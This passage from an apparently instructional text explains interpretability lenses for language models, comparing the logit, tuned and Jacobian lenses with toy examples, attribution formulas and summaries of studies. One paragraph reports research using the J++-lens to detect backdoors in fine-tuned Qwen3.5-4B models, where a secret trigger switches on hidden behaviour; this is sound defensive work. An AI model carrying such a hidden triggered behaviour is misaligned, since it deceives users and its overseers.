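| 20 | city | National | city | city |
| 23 | Paris | city | city | city |
| 24 | Paris | center | wide | city |
| 25 | Paris | Paris | wide | Paris |
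| 31 | Paris | heart | of | Paris |
| 32 | the | heart | of | a row of underscores |
| 34 (output) | Paris | city | of | Paris |
| *Next token in the text* | *the* | *city* | *of* | *Paris* |

Each column shows how the model's prediction for the token after the one in the heading changes across layers. In the "of" column, the top token changes from "city" to "Paris" at layer 25 and remains "Paris" except at layer 32. "Paris" may have been a close second there, so an investigator should check the probabilities before looking for a cause. In the "in" column, the model's output is "Paris", a natural continuation of "located in", although the text continues with "the". This mismatch is not an error of the lens.

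Each row of the grid shows different positions at the same layer. "Paris" is the top token at "in" from layer 23 and at "of" from layer 25. Attention in the layers between could have carried the answer from "in" to "of", but the two positions could also have reached it separately. The grid can't show which happened.

A reading can also be stable without being informative. In the column for the first word, "The", the fragment "Krie" is the top token in 18 of the 35 rows, though it is neither a sensible continuation nor the model's final prediction. The cell's colour may help if the reader knows what it represents. He, Shen and colleagues shade cells by probability on a logarithmic scale, whereas nostalgebraist coloured them by logit. A logit is high or low only relative to the other logits in the same cell, so a bright cell in a logit plot does not necessarily show a confident prediction.

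NDIF's Workbench can draw these heatmaps. In an exercise from Northeastern University, students enter a list of French words with their Chinese translations, leave the last translation blank, and look in the final column for the layers where English and Chinese words appear.

### Rank, probability and logit difference

Showing only the top token in each cell leaves out most of the distribution, so investigators also track the target token. They can plot its rank, probability or logit difference from the foil, and these measures may move in different directions. Suppose a model's vocabulary contains Rome, Paris and 100,000 other tokens, and each of the others has a logit of 0.

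| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rome's logit | 5 | 15 |
| Paris's logit | 3 | 17 |
| Rome's probability | 0.15% | 11.9% |
| Rome's rank | 1 | 2 |
| Rome minus Paris | +2 | −2 |

Between the two layers, Rome's probability rises eightyfold, its rank falls from first to second, and its logit lead over Paris becomes a deficit of the same size. These changes are consistent because each metric measures something different. Probability depends on the target's logit relative to those of the entire vocabulary, and both cities gained on the other 100,000 tokens. Rank depends on how many tokens score higher than the target, but not on how much higher. The logit difference compares only the target and foil.

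The right measure depends on the question. To explain why the model wrote Rome rather than Paris, the logit difference is the right choice. But it can be misleading in early layers, where a difference of 2 may separate the tokens ranked 4,000th and 9,000th, neither of which is close to being the model's prediction. The target's rank is therefore worth plotting beside it.

Thousands of tokens can have nearly equal logits in the middle of a model, so a small change in logits may move a token hundreds of places in rank. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a page of the TransformerLens documentation, tracks the rank of the token " road" after "Why did the chicken cross the" in a very small model. The rank starts at 4,442 for the embedding, improves to 78, slips to 387 one layer later and finishes at 6. The code counts from 0, so the final 6 means seventh place.

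Datta and colleagues use two of these measures. They track the correct answer's logit minus the average logit of the leading wrong answers to see whether the model is building a preference for the correct answer. To measure how far the model suppresses that answer, they use the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the correct one. They warn that a token's probability falls very quickly once it drops out of the leading group, so probabilities are a noisy guide to small changes among lower-ranked tokens.

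Nostalgebraist also compared whole distributions, using the KL divergence of each layer's prediction from the final one. In the toy example, this divergence is 0.35 for the early layer and 1.57 for the middle layer (in natural-logarithm units). The early layer, which favors no answer, is closer to the output than the middle layer, which strongly favors the wrong city, so a falling KL divergence is not the same as increasingly favoring the right answer. Readers of the original post objected that KL divergence isn't a true distance, since swapping the two distributions changes the result. Nostalgebraist then added plots that compared each layer with the input instead.

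### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens decodes the running total in the residual stream. To find which part of the model changed that total, the investigator can apply the same readout to each update separately, a method called direct logit attribution. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces this method as the logit lens's counterpart for a single layer or attention head.

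The final state is the sum of the embedding and all the attention and MLP updates, and multiplication by W_U preserves sums. Normalisation doesn't, because it divides by a number that depends on the whole state. The solution is to calculate that number once, from the complete final state, and use it for every part. With RMSNorm, this gives

z_target − z_foil = Σ_c (w_target − w_foil) · (g ⊙ c) / s

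where c runs over the embedding and every update, s is the root mean square of the final state, and g ⊙ c means that each number in c is multiplied by its learned scale. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) derives the corresponding rule for LayerNorm. Each part has its own mean subtracted, all parts share the standard deviation of the whole, and the learned offset enters once as a separate term.

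In the toy example, s is 5 and w_Rome − w_Paris is (2, −2). Suppose the attention and MLP blocks in the middle and last layers made the following updates.

| Part | Update | Contribution to Rome minus Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the early layer | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Middle attention | (1, 0) | +0.4 |
| Middle MLP | (−1, 6) | −2.8 |
| Last attention | (6, −2) | +3.2 |
| Last MLP | (0, −4) | +1.6 |
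| Total | (7, 1) | +2.4 |

In the middle layer, the MLP put Paris ahead, while the attention block slightly favoured Rome. In the last layer, both blocks favoured Rome, attention mostly by adding to the Rome direction and the MLP only by removing part of the Paris direction.

If each update were normalised by its own size, the middle attention update (1, 0) and the last MLP update (0, −4) would both score 2.83, although the second is four times as large, and the scores would no longer add up to 2.4. TransformerLens therefore saves the scale from the original run and reuses it for every part.

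Adding up the contributions in order gives 0, −2.4 and +2.4, the same as the three lens readings. These match only because the middle and last states happen to have the same root mean square. If the middle state had been (0.5, 3.5), the lens reading would still have been −2.4, because the lens divides each state by that state's own scale, but the running sum would have been −1.2. TransformerLens's function for normalising a stack of states uses one saved scale for all of them, by default the final state's, so its output is the running sum. In a model without offsets, this gives the same ranks as the lens but different logit differences and probabilities.

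The choice of a foil matters here as well. Everything up to the early layer adds 0.4 to the logit of Rome, but it also adds 0.4 to the logits of Paris and "the", so it has no effect on the probabilities. An attribution of Rome's logit alone would still credit it with 0.4. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that a constant added to every logit cancels in a logit difference. For a single token, the paper removes such constants by subtracting the average row of W_U from the token's row. Its decomposition assumes a model that normalises the input of each block, as GPT-2 does. Models that normalise the stream after each addition, such as the original BERT, need a different decomposition.

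He, Shen and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3.5-2B has to continue a prompt with the appropriate next step when nobody has checked a source yet. The model's logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume", and the contributions of the embedding and all the layers sum to within 0.04 of this difference. A layer's small net contribution can be the result of larger opposing effects. The last layer contributes only 0.7 logits, but directions in W_U related to checking and verification contribute 3.5 at that layer, and other directions cancel most of it.

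*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the method to study prompts with an instruction not to use a certain word. When the model avoided the word, the MLPs contributed +9.7 logits to it and attention contributed −1.2. When the model used the word, the figures were +12.4 and −0.8. The MLP contributions therefore differed by 2.7 logits between the two outcomes, and the attention contributions by 0.4. These figures are for one token's logit, not its difference from another token's, so part of the MLP contribution may have raised other words too. Without the instruction, the same two groups of prompts had nearly identical contributions, so the gap is less likely to have existed before the instruction was added.

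An attention block's update is itself a sum, so it can be broken down further. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) divides it by attention head and by the token each head read from. It then adds up the contributions from each of two groups of input tokens to measure how much each group pushed the model towards a particular next token.

All of these figures measure only an update's direct effect on the output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists the indirect effects they miss. Later attention heads may amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and cancellation can even give the earlier head's real effect the opposite sign to its score. An update with no direct effect on the answer may also change it through later MLPs. Both problems are worst for early layers because they have the most layers after them.

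Even the last block's contribution only approximates the effect of removing it. Without the last MLP's update, the toy model's final state would be (7, 5), with a root mean square of 6.08, and Rome would lead by 0.66. Subtracting the MLP's contribution of 1.6 from the total gives 0.8 instead, because the attribution still divides by the original root mean square of 5. The effect of removing the middle MLP's update could be much harder to predict, because the last MLP may have written (0, −4) in response to the strong Paris component and might write something else once that component was gone.

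### Decoding and use

A lens reading of 72 per cent for Paris means that the final readout, applied directly to this state, would give Paris that probability. It does not mean that the rest of the model uses the state as "Paris". In the toy example, the last layer may have detected the Paris component and corrected it. It may instead have added a fixed bias toward Rome, or copied Rome from another position, without using the Paris component. All of these mechanisms would produce the same three lens readings.

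Information can also determine the answer several layers later without ever appearing in a heatmap. Later layers apply their own weight matrices to the stream, and these may respond to directions that hardly affect any token's logit. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" for this reason, and wrote that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

A token is also a coarse label for what a state contains. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The prompt is clearly about a software bug, but the score for "bug" doesn't show which sense is meant, because all senses of the word share one row of W_U. He, Shen and colleagues had to split the rows into smaller components to separate the software sense from the insect sense.

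*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) separates whether a state can be decoded from whether the model uses it. The researchers trained small transformers that apply the same few layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. In one model, the lens showed each intermediate entity at its own position in the chain, with peak probabilities of about 0.90 or more, even at the 12th and 13th steps, although the longest training examples had only 11. The researchers then replaced the state at the 12th step with one from a chain that started from a different entity. The 13th entity changed to match the replacement in 56 per cent of cases. The decoding probability and the replacement rate measure different things, but a state that the lens could decode with near certainty determined the next step only about half the time.

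## Where the logit lens misleads and when to use a fitted lens

In the toy example with Rome and Paris, the logit lens gave Paris a 72 per cent probability at the middle state (1, 7), because W_U associates the second number in the state with Paris. But training fits W_U only to the last layer, and the middle layer may use the two numbers differently. Suppose the last layer swaps them in every text. A large second number at the middle layer then becomes a large first number at the end, so (1, 7) already stood for Rome. A single run cannot show whether the last layer replaced one answer with another or only changed the format of the same answer, because its update is (6, −6) in both cases.

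A fitted lens can distinguish the two cases because it estimates its map for each layer from many texts. Here the map would swap the two numbers, turning (1, 7) into (7, 1), and Rome would have 72 per cent at the middle layer. The two main kinds, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, estimate the map differently and can give different readings of the same state.

### Directions that change between layers

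In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found signs of such changes of format in real models. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the states, a table of how each pair of numbers varies together across texts. Neighbouring layers had similar matrices, and the similarity fell as the layers got further apart. The matrix for the final layer, whose states W_U is trained to decode, often differed sharply even from those of the layers just before it.

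A few numbers in the state can also be far larger than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. They affect the lens because normalisation divides by the size of the whole state. If a state has 8,192 numbers of size 1 and one of them grows to 1,000, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 11, and the readout shrinks all the others about elevenfold. A logit difference that depends on those numbers shrinks by the same factor, even though nothing about the target or the foil has changed.

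The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist reported that it failed on the GPT-Neo models. Running each state through the model's last layer before the readout, as nostalgebraist proposed, helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, so the lens showed the current token instead of a prediction of the next one. Few people investigate these models now, but the lens's failures on them show that success on one model family does not guarantee success on another.

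### Tokens that the readout favours

The logit lens can also give some tokens too much probability regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over many positions, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in the readout. A divergence of 4 bits means the lens typically gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of their average probability in the final output. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large, is only 0.0068 bits.

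A token's probability can rise from layer to layer just because the bias shrinks. Someone who knew the direction of the bias could predict part of the change without seeing the prompt. Belrose and colleagues therefore argue that one cannot read a sequence of logit-lens predictions as a belief that the model updates on evidence.

One source of bias is the learned offset that GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds to every state. W_U turns this offset into a fixed logit for each token, the same at every layer and for every text. In an informal replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, these fixed logits correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at r = 0.656. Subtracting them worsened the correct token's typical rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer had come from favouring common tokens.

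A contrast prompt removes this bias, because the offset adds the same amount to the logit difference on both prompts. Models with RMSNorm usually have no offset, but a large component shared by most states at a layer can favour some tokens in much the same way.

### Early layers and concepts without a token

Readings from early layers are often fragments with no relation to the prompt. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the readout gives generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. At the lower layers, the model may already have identified the spider and stored it in directions that W_U does not match, or it may not have identified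 it yet. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish these cases.

Some concepts stay invisible at every layer because no single token names them. W_U has one row per token, so a readout may at best show "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, the idea of blackmail appears only as "black". Fitted lenses that end in W_U have the same limit. The readout is also just a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any indication of how the model relates them.

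To get around this limit, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete. They averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and corrected for the covariance of the states. On 126 prompts that required an unstated concept of one to four tokens, the template lens found four-token words about as reliably as one-token words, while the Jacobian lens did much worse as the number of tokens grew. However, the template lens needs a few hundred model runs per word and can find only words listed in advance.

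### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct both the mismatch of directions and the bias:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

A_ℓ is a d × d matrix and b_ℓ is a vector of length d, each specific to layer ℓ. A_ℓ maps the layer's directions to those of the last layer, and b_ℓ accounts for the average updates from later layers. The logit lens treats these updates as zero, which they generally are not.

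Suppose the later layers of the toy model add (2, 0) on average, and the early state is (1, 1). The logit lens gives Rome, Paris and "the" 33 per cent each. Adding the average update gives (3, 1), which raises Rome's probability to 63 per cent. This is a better guess at the output, but the preference for Rome comes entirely from the average update across texts, since (1, 1) favours neither city.

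To fit the lens, the researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

loss_ℓ = average of KL(p_L ‖ p_ℓ)

where p_L is the model's final distribution and p_ℓ the lens's distribution at the same position. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all, and a full set of lenses took under an hour on eight A40 GPUs. No one has to label any text, because the model's own output serves as the answer.

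The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth on the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token; a perplexity of 50 is as bad as a uniform guess among 50 tokens. The tuned lens also had much lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B and gave readable predictions at layers where the logit lens did not. A map fitted at one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked at neighbouring layers with little loss. The loss tended to be larger between layers with less similar covariance (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the researchers' explanation of what the map corrects.

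These gains are in predicting the model's output, which is close to what the lens is trained to do, so they do not show that the model has already computed the predicted token by the state the lens reads.

### Skipping ahead to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens often shows the final answer where it should show an intermediate step. In one of their prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars before it can give the planet's colour. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. "Mars" appears lower in the list in some tuned-lens readouts.

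Their explanation is that early states already indicate what kind of token will come next. If the answer will be a colour, the tuned lens can reduce its loss by predicting a likely colour. It can also exploit a correlation between a state and an answer that the model gets from another position. Suppose attention brings the answer from position 10 to position 20 in a late layer, and the earlier state at position 20 merely tends to occur in texts with that answer. A map trained on outputs will use this correlation, although changing the earlier state at position 20 would not change the answer.

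Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens on the model's own output, rather than on correct answers, does not push it to learn more than the model has learned. Their argument rules out a lens that adds facts the model hasn't learned, but the lens could still produce the model's answer several layers before the model does, which is the problem here.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly by removing b_ℓ from the tuned lens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts were then almost the same as the logit lens's. The full tuned lens's better predictions at those layers therefore came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt. An investigator tracing one token should be very wary of an early tuned-lens reading that agrees with the output.

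The tuned lens is still the right choice for measuring how early one could predict the output from the hidden state. Finding when the model computed the answer, or what it computed on the way, requires other evidence.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who published their paper in July 2026, estimate the map from the effect of a state on later computation:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

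p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_(ℓ,t) is the state after layer ℓ at position t, and h_(L,t′) is the final state at the same or a later position. The derivative is a d × d table called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final state changes as the j-th number of the earlier state changes. In the toy model that swaps its two numbers, raising the second number of the middle state by 0.1 raises the first number of the final state by 0.1. The Jacobian therefore has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying (1, 7) by it gives (7, 1).

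The average over positions includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one, whereas the logit lens and the tuned lens read a state only as a prediction of the next token. In a text of 128 tokens, the state at position 50 can affect the final state there and, through attention, those at positions 51 to 128. A direction that leads the model to write "spider" ten tokens later therefore counts towards "spider", even if it hardly affects the next word.

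Averaging over many prompts separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. A direction for Mars may raise the probability of "red" in a question about colour, "rover" in an article about spacecraft, and "Roman" in a text about mythology. These effects partly cancel across many texts, while the shared effect remains: the model becomes more likely to write "Mars".

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. At a single position, the final state is h_ℓ plus all later updates, so its derivative is

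∂h_L / ∂h_ℓ = I + ∂(later updates) / ∂h_ℓ

where I is the identity. The logit lens omits the second term, and thus the way later layers respond to the state. Near the end of the model few updates remain, so the two lenses agree. The relation also provides a test of the code, because setting J_ℓ to the identity must reproduce the logit lens exactly.

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens does not add a vector for the average update. This avoids readings that come from the average text alone, but it is probably one reason the lens predicts the next token poorly.

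### What fitting costs and where the lens works

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the training data. Each sequence needs one ordinary run of the model and d backward passes, which compute the derivatives for all layers at once. With d = 8,192, the full set needs 8.2 million backward passes, which cover about a billion tokens in total. Far fewer sequences may be enough, since on Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on ten already found intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did, and more data brought modest improvements.

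The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the state one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the published code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, because states there have unusual statistics. The code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. For texts of equal length, this changes J_ℓ only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes.

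In Sonnet 4.5, the lens was informative from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts looked like noise, and later ones mostly showed the next token, as the logit lens does. In an 80-layer model, this would be roughly layers 30 to 74, but the range has to be checked for each model. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers hold no concepts the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read them.

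*J-Space* reports that on the spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, "Spiders" appears in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, words such as "legs" and "claws" rank highest. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens's top words named what the sentence was about and were not plausible continuations of it. This result comes from one prompt with a known intermediate step.

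### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, including two-step questions, arithmetic and rhymes. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens succeeded if it placed the concept among its top k tokens at any layer, and its score combined the results for many values of k. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations and larger on the other four sets. The tuned lens scored lowest overall.

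The tests suited the Jacobian lens in some respects. Its developers also designed the tests, and every intermediate concept was a single token. In the rhyme and association tests, they read the state just before a line break or a full stop, so a lens that reports the next token had little chance of showing the concept. These tests fairly show what the tuned lens misses, but they don't show that it is bad at reporting the next token, which is its purpose.

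The order changed when Gurnee and colleagues measured agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens agreed most at every depth, and the Jacobian lens agreed least through most of the model. The researchers consider the Jacobian lens's low agreement an advantage because they do not want a lens that anticipates the output. They also describe the logit lens as very useful in practice because it captures much of the same content in the later layers.

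| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map applied to the state | None | A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ | J_ℓ h_ℓ |
| Basis of the fit | None | The model's final distributions | Average effect on current and later final states |
| Cost of fitting | None | About 66 million tokens in the original recipe | d backward passes for each of 10 to 1,000 texts |
| Most useful for | A first look; late layers | How early the output becomes predictable | Unstated concepts in the middle layers |
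| Main fault | Noise and token bias in earlier layers | Shows the answer too soon | Predicts the next token poorly |

### The replication on GPT-2

The informal replication compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). On 60 new prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The Jacobian lens had the better median rank at none of the 11 layers tested on the small model and at 1 of 23 on the medium one, where the median ranks were 220 and 221. On the small model, the logit lens's median ranks were between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's were in the thousands at early layers and between about 5 and 38 at the last two.

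An error in the formula is unlikely to explain the result. With J_ℓ set to the identity, the code matched the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives agreed with direct measurements to within one part in a million. Leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the lens improved its average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the lens still lost at every layer.

The first fit used only 30 sequences, against 1,000 in the original work, but the small sample probably doesn't explain the poor result. A new fit with 150 sequences made almost no difference, and ten had been enough on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may need more data than Sonnet 4.5, but there is no evidence of that in the replication.

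The choice of measure is a better reason for caution. Gurnee and colleagues had reported that their lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, so the main result on GPT-2 agrees with their paper. It does not test their original claim that the lens finds unstated concepts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less for a fitted lens to correct.

The replication also tested tokens further ahead, which is closer to the Jacobian lens's purpose. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens gave the next five tokens of the text log-probabilities 8 to 9 lower than the logit lens did, a factor of at least 3,000 in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 for the first token to 7.3 for the fifth. This result is harder to dismiss, but the tokens that follow in a text are mostly ordinary words, and a lens can fail to predict them while correctly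 showing what the text is about.

A lens that always predicts common tokens can score well on next-token rank without using any information from the state. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J_ℓ made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers by this measure, but across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them commas, spaces and similar filler.

The replication is a good reason to prefer the logit lens on GPT-2, but it is weak evidence about larger models. A fair test on those would use prompts with known intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and do not know how the structure they describe depends on model size.

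### The J++-lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens tries to reduce noise in the Jacobian lens. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's states into eight clusters of similar states, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight results:

J⁺⁺_ℓ = w_1 J_(ℓ,1) + … + w_8 J_(ℓ,8)

The weights can be negative. The method sets them so that the lens shows the intermediate step in a set of training questions, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. It also changes the backward pass so that less noise builds up from layer to layer. The method still produces one d × d matrix per layer, so reading a state takes no more computation than before. But the fit depends on labelled questions, and the lens may work best on concepts similar to those in them.

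Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J++-lens on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They computed how fine-tuning had changed the weights, then used the J++-lens, the logit lens and the ordinary Jacobian lens to turn the main directions of change into tokens. The J++-lens ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11. It placed such a word among its top ten tokens in 11 settings.

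The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the median rank over layers in 10 of the 12 settings, but it rarely improved the rank for all layers combined because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. When the researchers decoded differences between activations instead of weights, both lenses gave mixed results. The strong result for the J++-lens is therefore about directions in the weights and may not apply to reading the state at one token.

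### Choosing and checking a lens

Investigators should try the logit lens first because it has no fitted map that could be wrong. If the target overtakes the foil only in the last layers and the earlier readouts make sense, a fitted lens may add little. If the middle-layer readouts are fragments, or the question concerns an unstated step, the Jacobian lens is the better choice. When two lenses disagree about whether the target or the foil leads at a layer, investigators should report both readings and use an intervention to decide between them.

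The host may limit the choice of lens. For Llama 3.1 70B, where d = 8,192, each layer's lens matrix has 67 million numbers and takes up 134 MB at 16 bits, or 10.7 GB for all 80 layers. A state at one position and layer takes up only 16 kB, so for a few tokens, downloading the states is far easier than uploading the matrices. Fitting a lens usually requires the weights, because a tuned lens needs states from millions of tokens and a Jacobian lens needs backward passes, which a host that returns activations may not allow.

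Some models already have fitted lenses, which avoids this work. Belrose and colleagues released tuned lenses for the open-weight models in common use at the time. Neuronpedia publishes Jacobians for several models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for locating uncertainty in a model's reasoning, uses published Jacobians where they exist and otherwise estimates them from generic, unlabelled prompts. A J++-lens for Qwen3.5-4B is also public.

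A pre-fitted lens should match the exact checkpoint, or saved version of the weights. Software may not catch a mismatch. For example, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, so a lens fitted to one loads into the other without an error. The investigator needs to check the layer numbering and the learned scale, as with the logit lens, and also whether the fitted readout includes the model's last layer.

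Using a base model's lens on a fine-tuned version is sometimes reasonable. Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, it did about as well as a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. On general text, its divergence from the model's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used a base model's Jacobian lens to read how fine-tuning had changed activations. A shared lens makes sense there, because if each model had its own lens, differences in the readings could come from the lenses as well as the activations. The Vicuna result does not establish that Jacobian lenses transfer equally well, especially after extensive retraining.

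A short test can reveal a poor match between a fitted lens and the model. On a few thousand tokens of ordinary text, a tuned lens should come closer to the model's output than the logit lens does at most layers. For a Jacobian lens, ten or twenty prompts with known intermediate concepts are a better test, for the reasons shown in the GPT-2 replication.

Any lens also needs control readouts on unrelated prompts. If "spider" appears among the top ten tokens at layer 22, the investigator runs the same lens at the same layer on perhaps 50 prompts unrelated to spiders, reading each at a comparable position. If "spider" appears in 30 of them, the first reading means little. If it appears in none, its true rate on such prompts is probably below 6 per cent. The investigator can also count, with no extra work, how many different top tokens the lens produces across the 50 prompts. This count would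 have immediately revealed the nine filler tokens on GPT-2.

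## What lens studies have found between input and output

Lens studies give a rough picture of how predictions normally develop from layer to layer. Investigators need this baseline to judge whether a readout is unusual. The studies also describe cases where the middle layers contain another language, another answer or uncertainty that does not appear in the output. Three of the eight studies below only read activations. The other five also change them, which gives stronger evidence when the change tests the same claim as the readout.

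### How a prediction develops

The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* examined the intermediate predictions of a 48-layer GPT-2 model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. Readouts from the first layers were often nonsense. Slightly later ones tended to be words of the right grammatical type. By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice was usually among the leading candidates, and the remaining layers mostly reordered them. After "an aut", an earlier readout was "oreceptor", which forms the neuroscience term "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". Later layers did not always improve the prediction. After "model with 175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma, but the text continues with "billion".

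One example in the post is an exception to the pattern. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" in one sentence and began the next with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. It could have done this by copying the earlier phrase, yet "plasma" ranked low until the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank through the layers, so the model may have stored it there and copied it across late. A token that appears suddenly near the output may therefore have been available at another position in earlier layers. It may also have been present at the same position in a form that the logit lens could not decode.

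The post gives examples from a few passages, with no counts or interventions. Newer studies mostly track something narrower than the next token. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for an unstated intermediate fact in four open-weight models. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, the Jacobian lens showed the fact many layers before the logit lens did. In Gemma-4-E4B, both lenses showed it at the same depth, close to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the Jacobian lens showed it from about layer 17 under favourable conditions. It is therefore reasonable to expect a good guess at the next token by the middle layers of GPT-2, but in current models the depth at which content becomes readable depends on the model and the lens.

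### English words on the way to Chinese

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, early 2024) tested a popular belief that language models translate everything into English internally. The study used the three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", and left the model to supply the Chinese for "flower". The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly at every layer.

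In the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability, and the entropy was about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and shot up in the last five layers. The output probabilities alone would have shown only the high probability of the Chinese word. All three model sizes showed the same pattern on 353 translation prompts and on a task that asked for a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

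The choice of lens mattered. A tuned lens would probably have shown the Chinese word early and hidden the effect.

Llama 2 may translate "fleur" into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word, because English dominated the training text. Both explanations predict the same curves, so a readout cannot distinguish them. The logit lens's general bias toward common tokens may also have exaggerated the English word's lead, although it would not explain why the lens showed "flower" rather than some other English word. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English equivalent, so an English stage does not seem necessary for every task.

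### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for alphabets. Models were asked to transliterate words, or write their sounds in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens showed the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" in layers 20 to 40. Together these spell the word's sound in Latin letters, although neither the input nor the output was in Latin script.

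To measure how common this was, the researchers counted the steps at which such a fragment was the top token with a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, fragments appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts, over 130 words. Four other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

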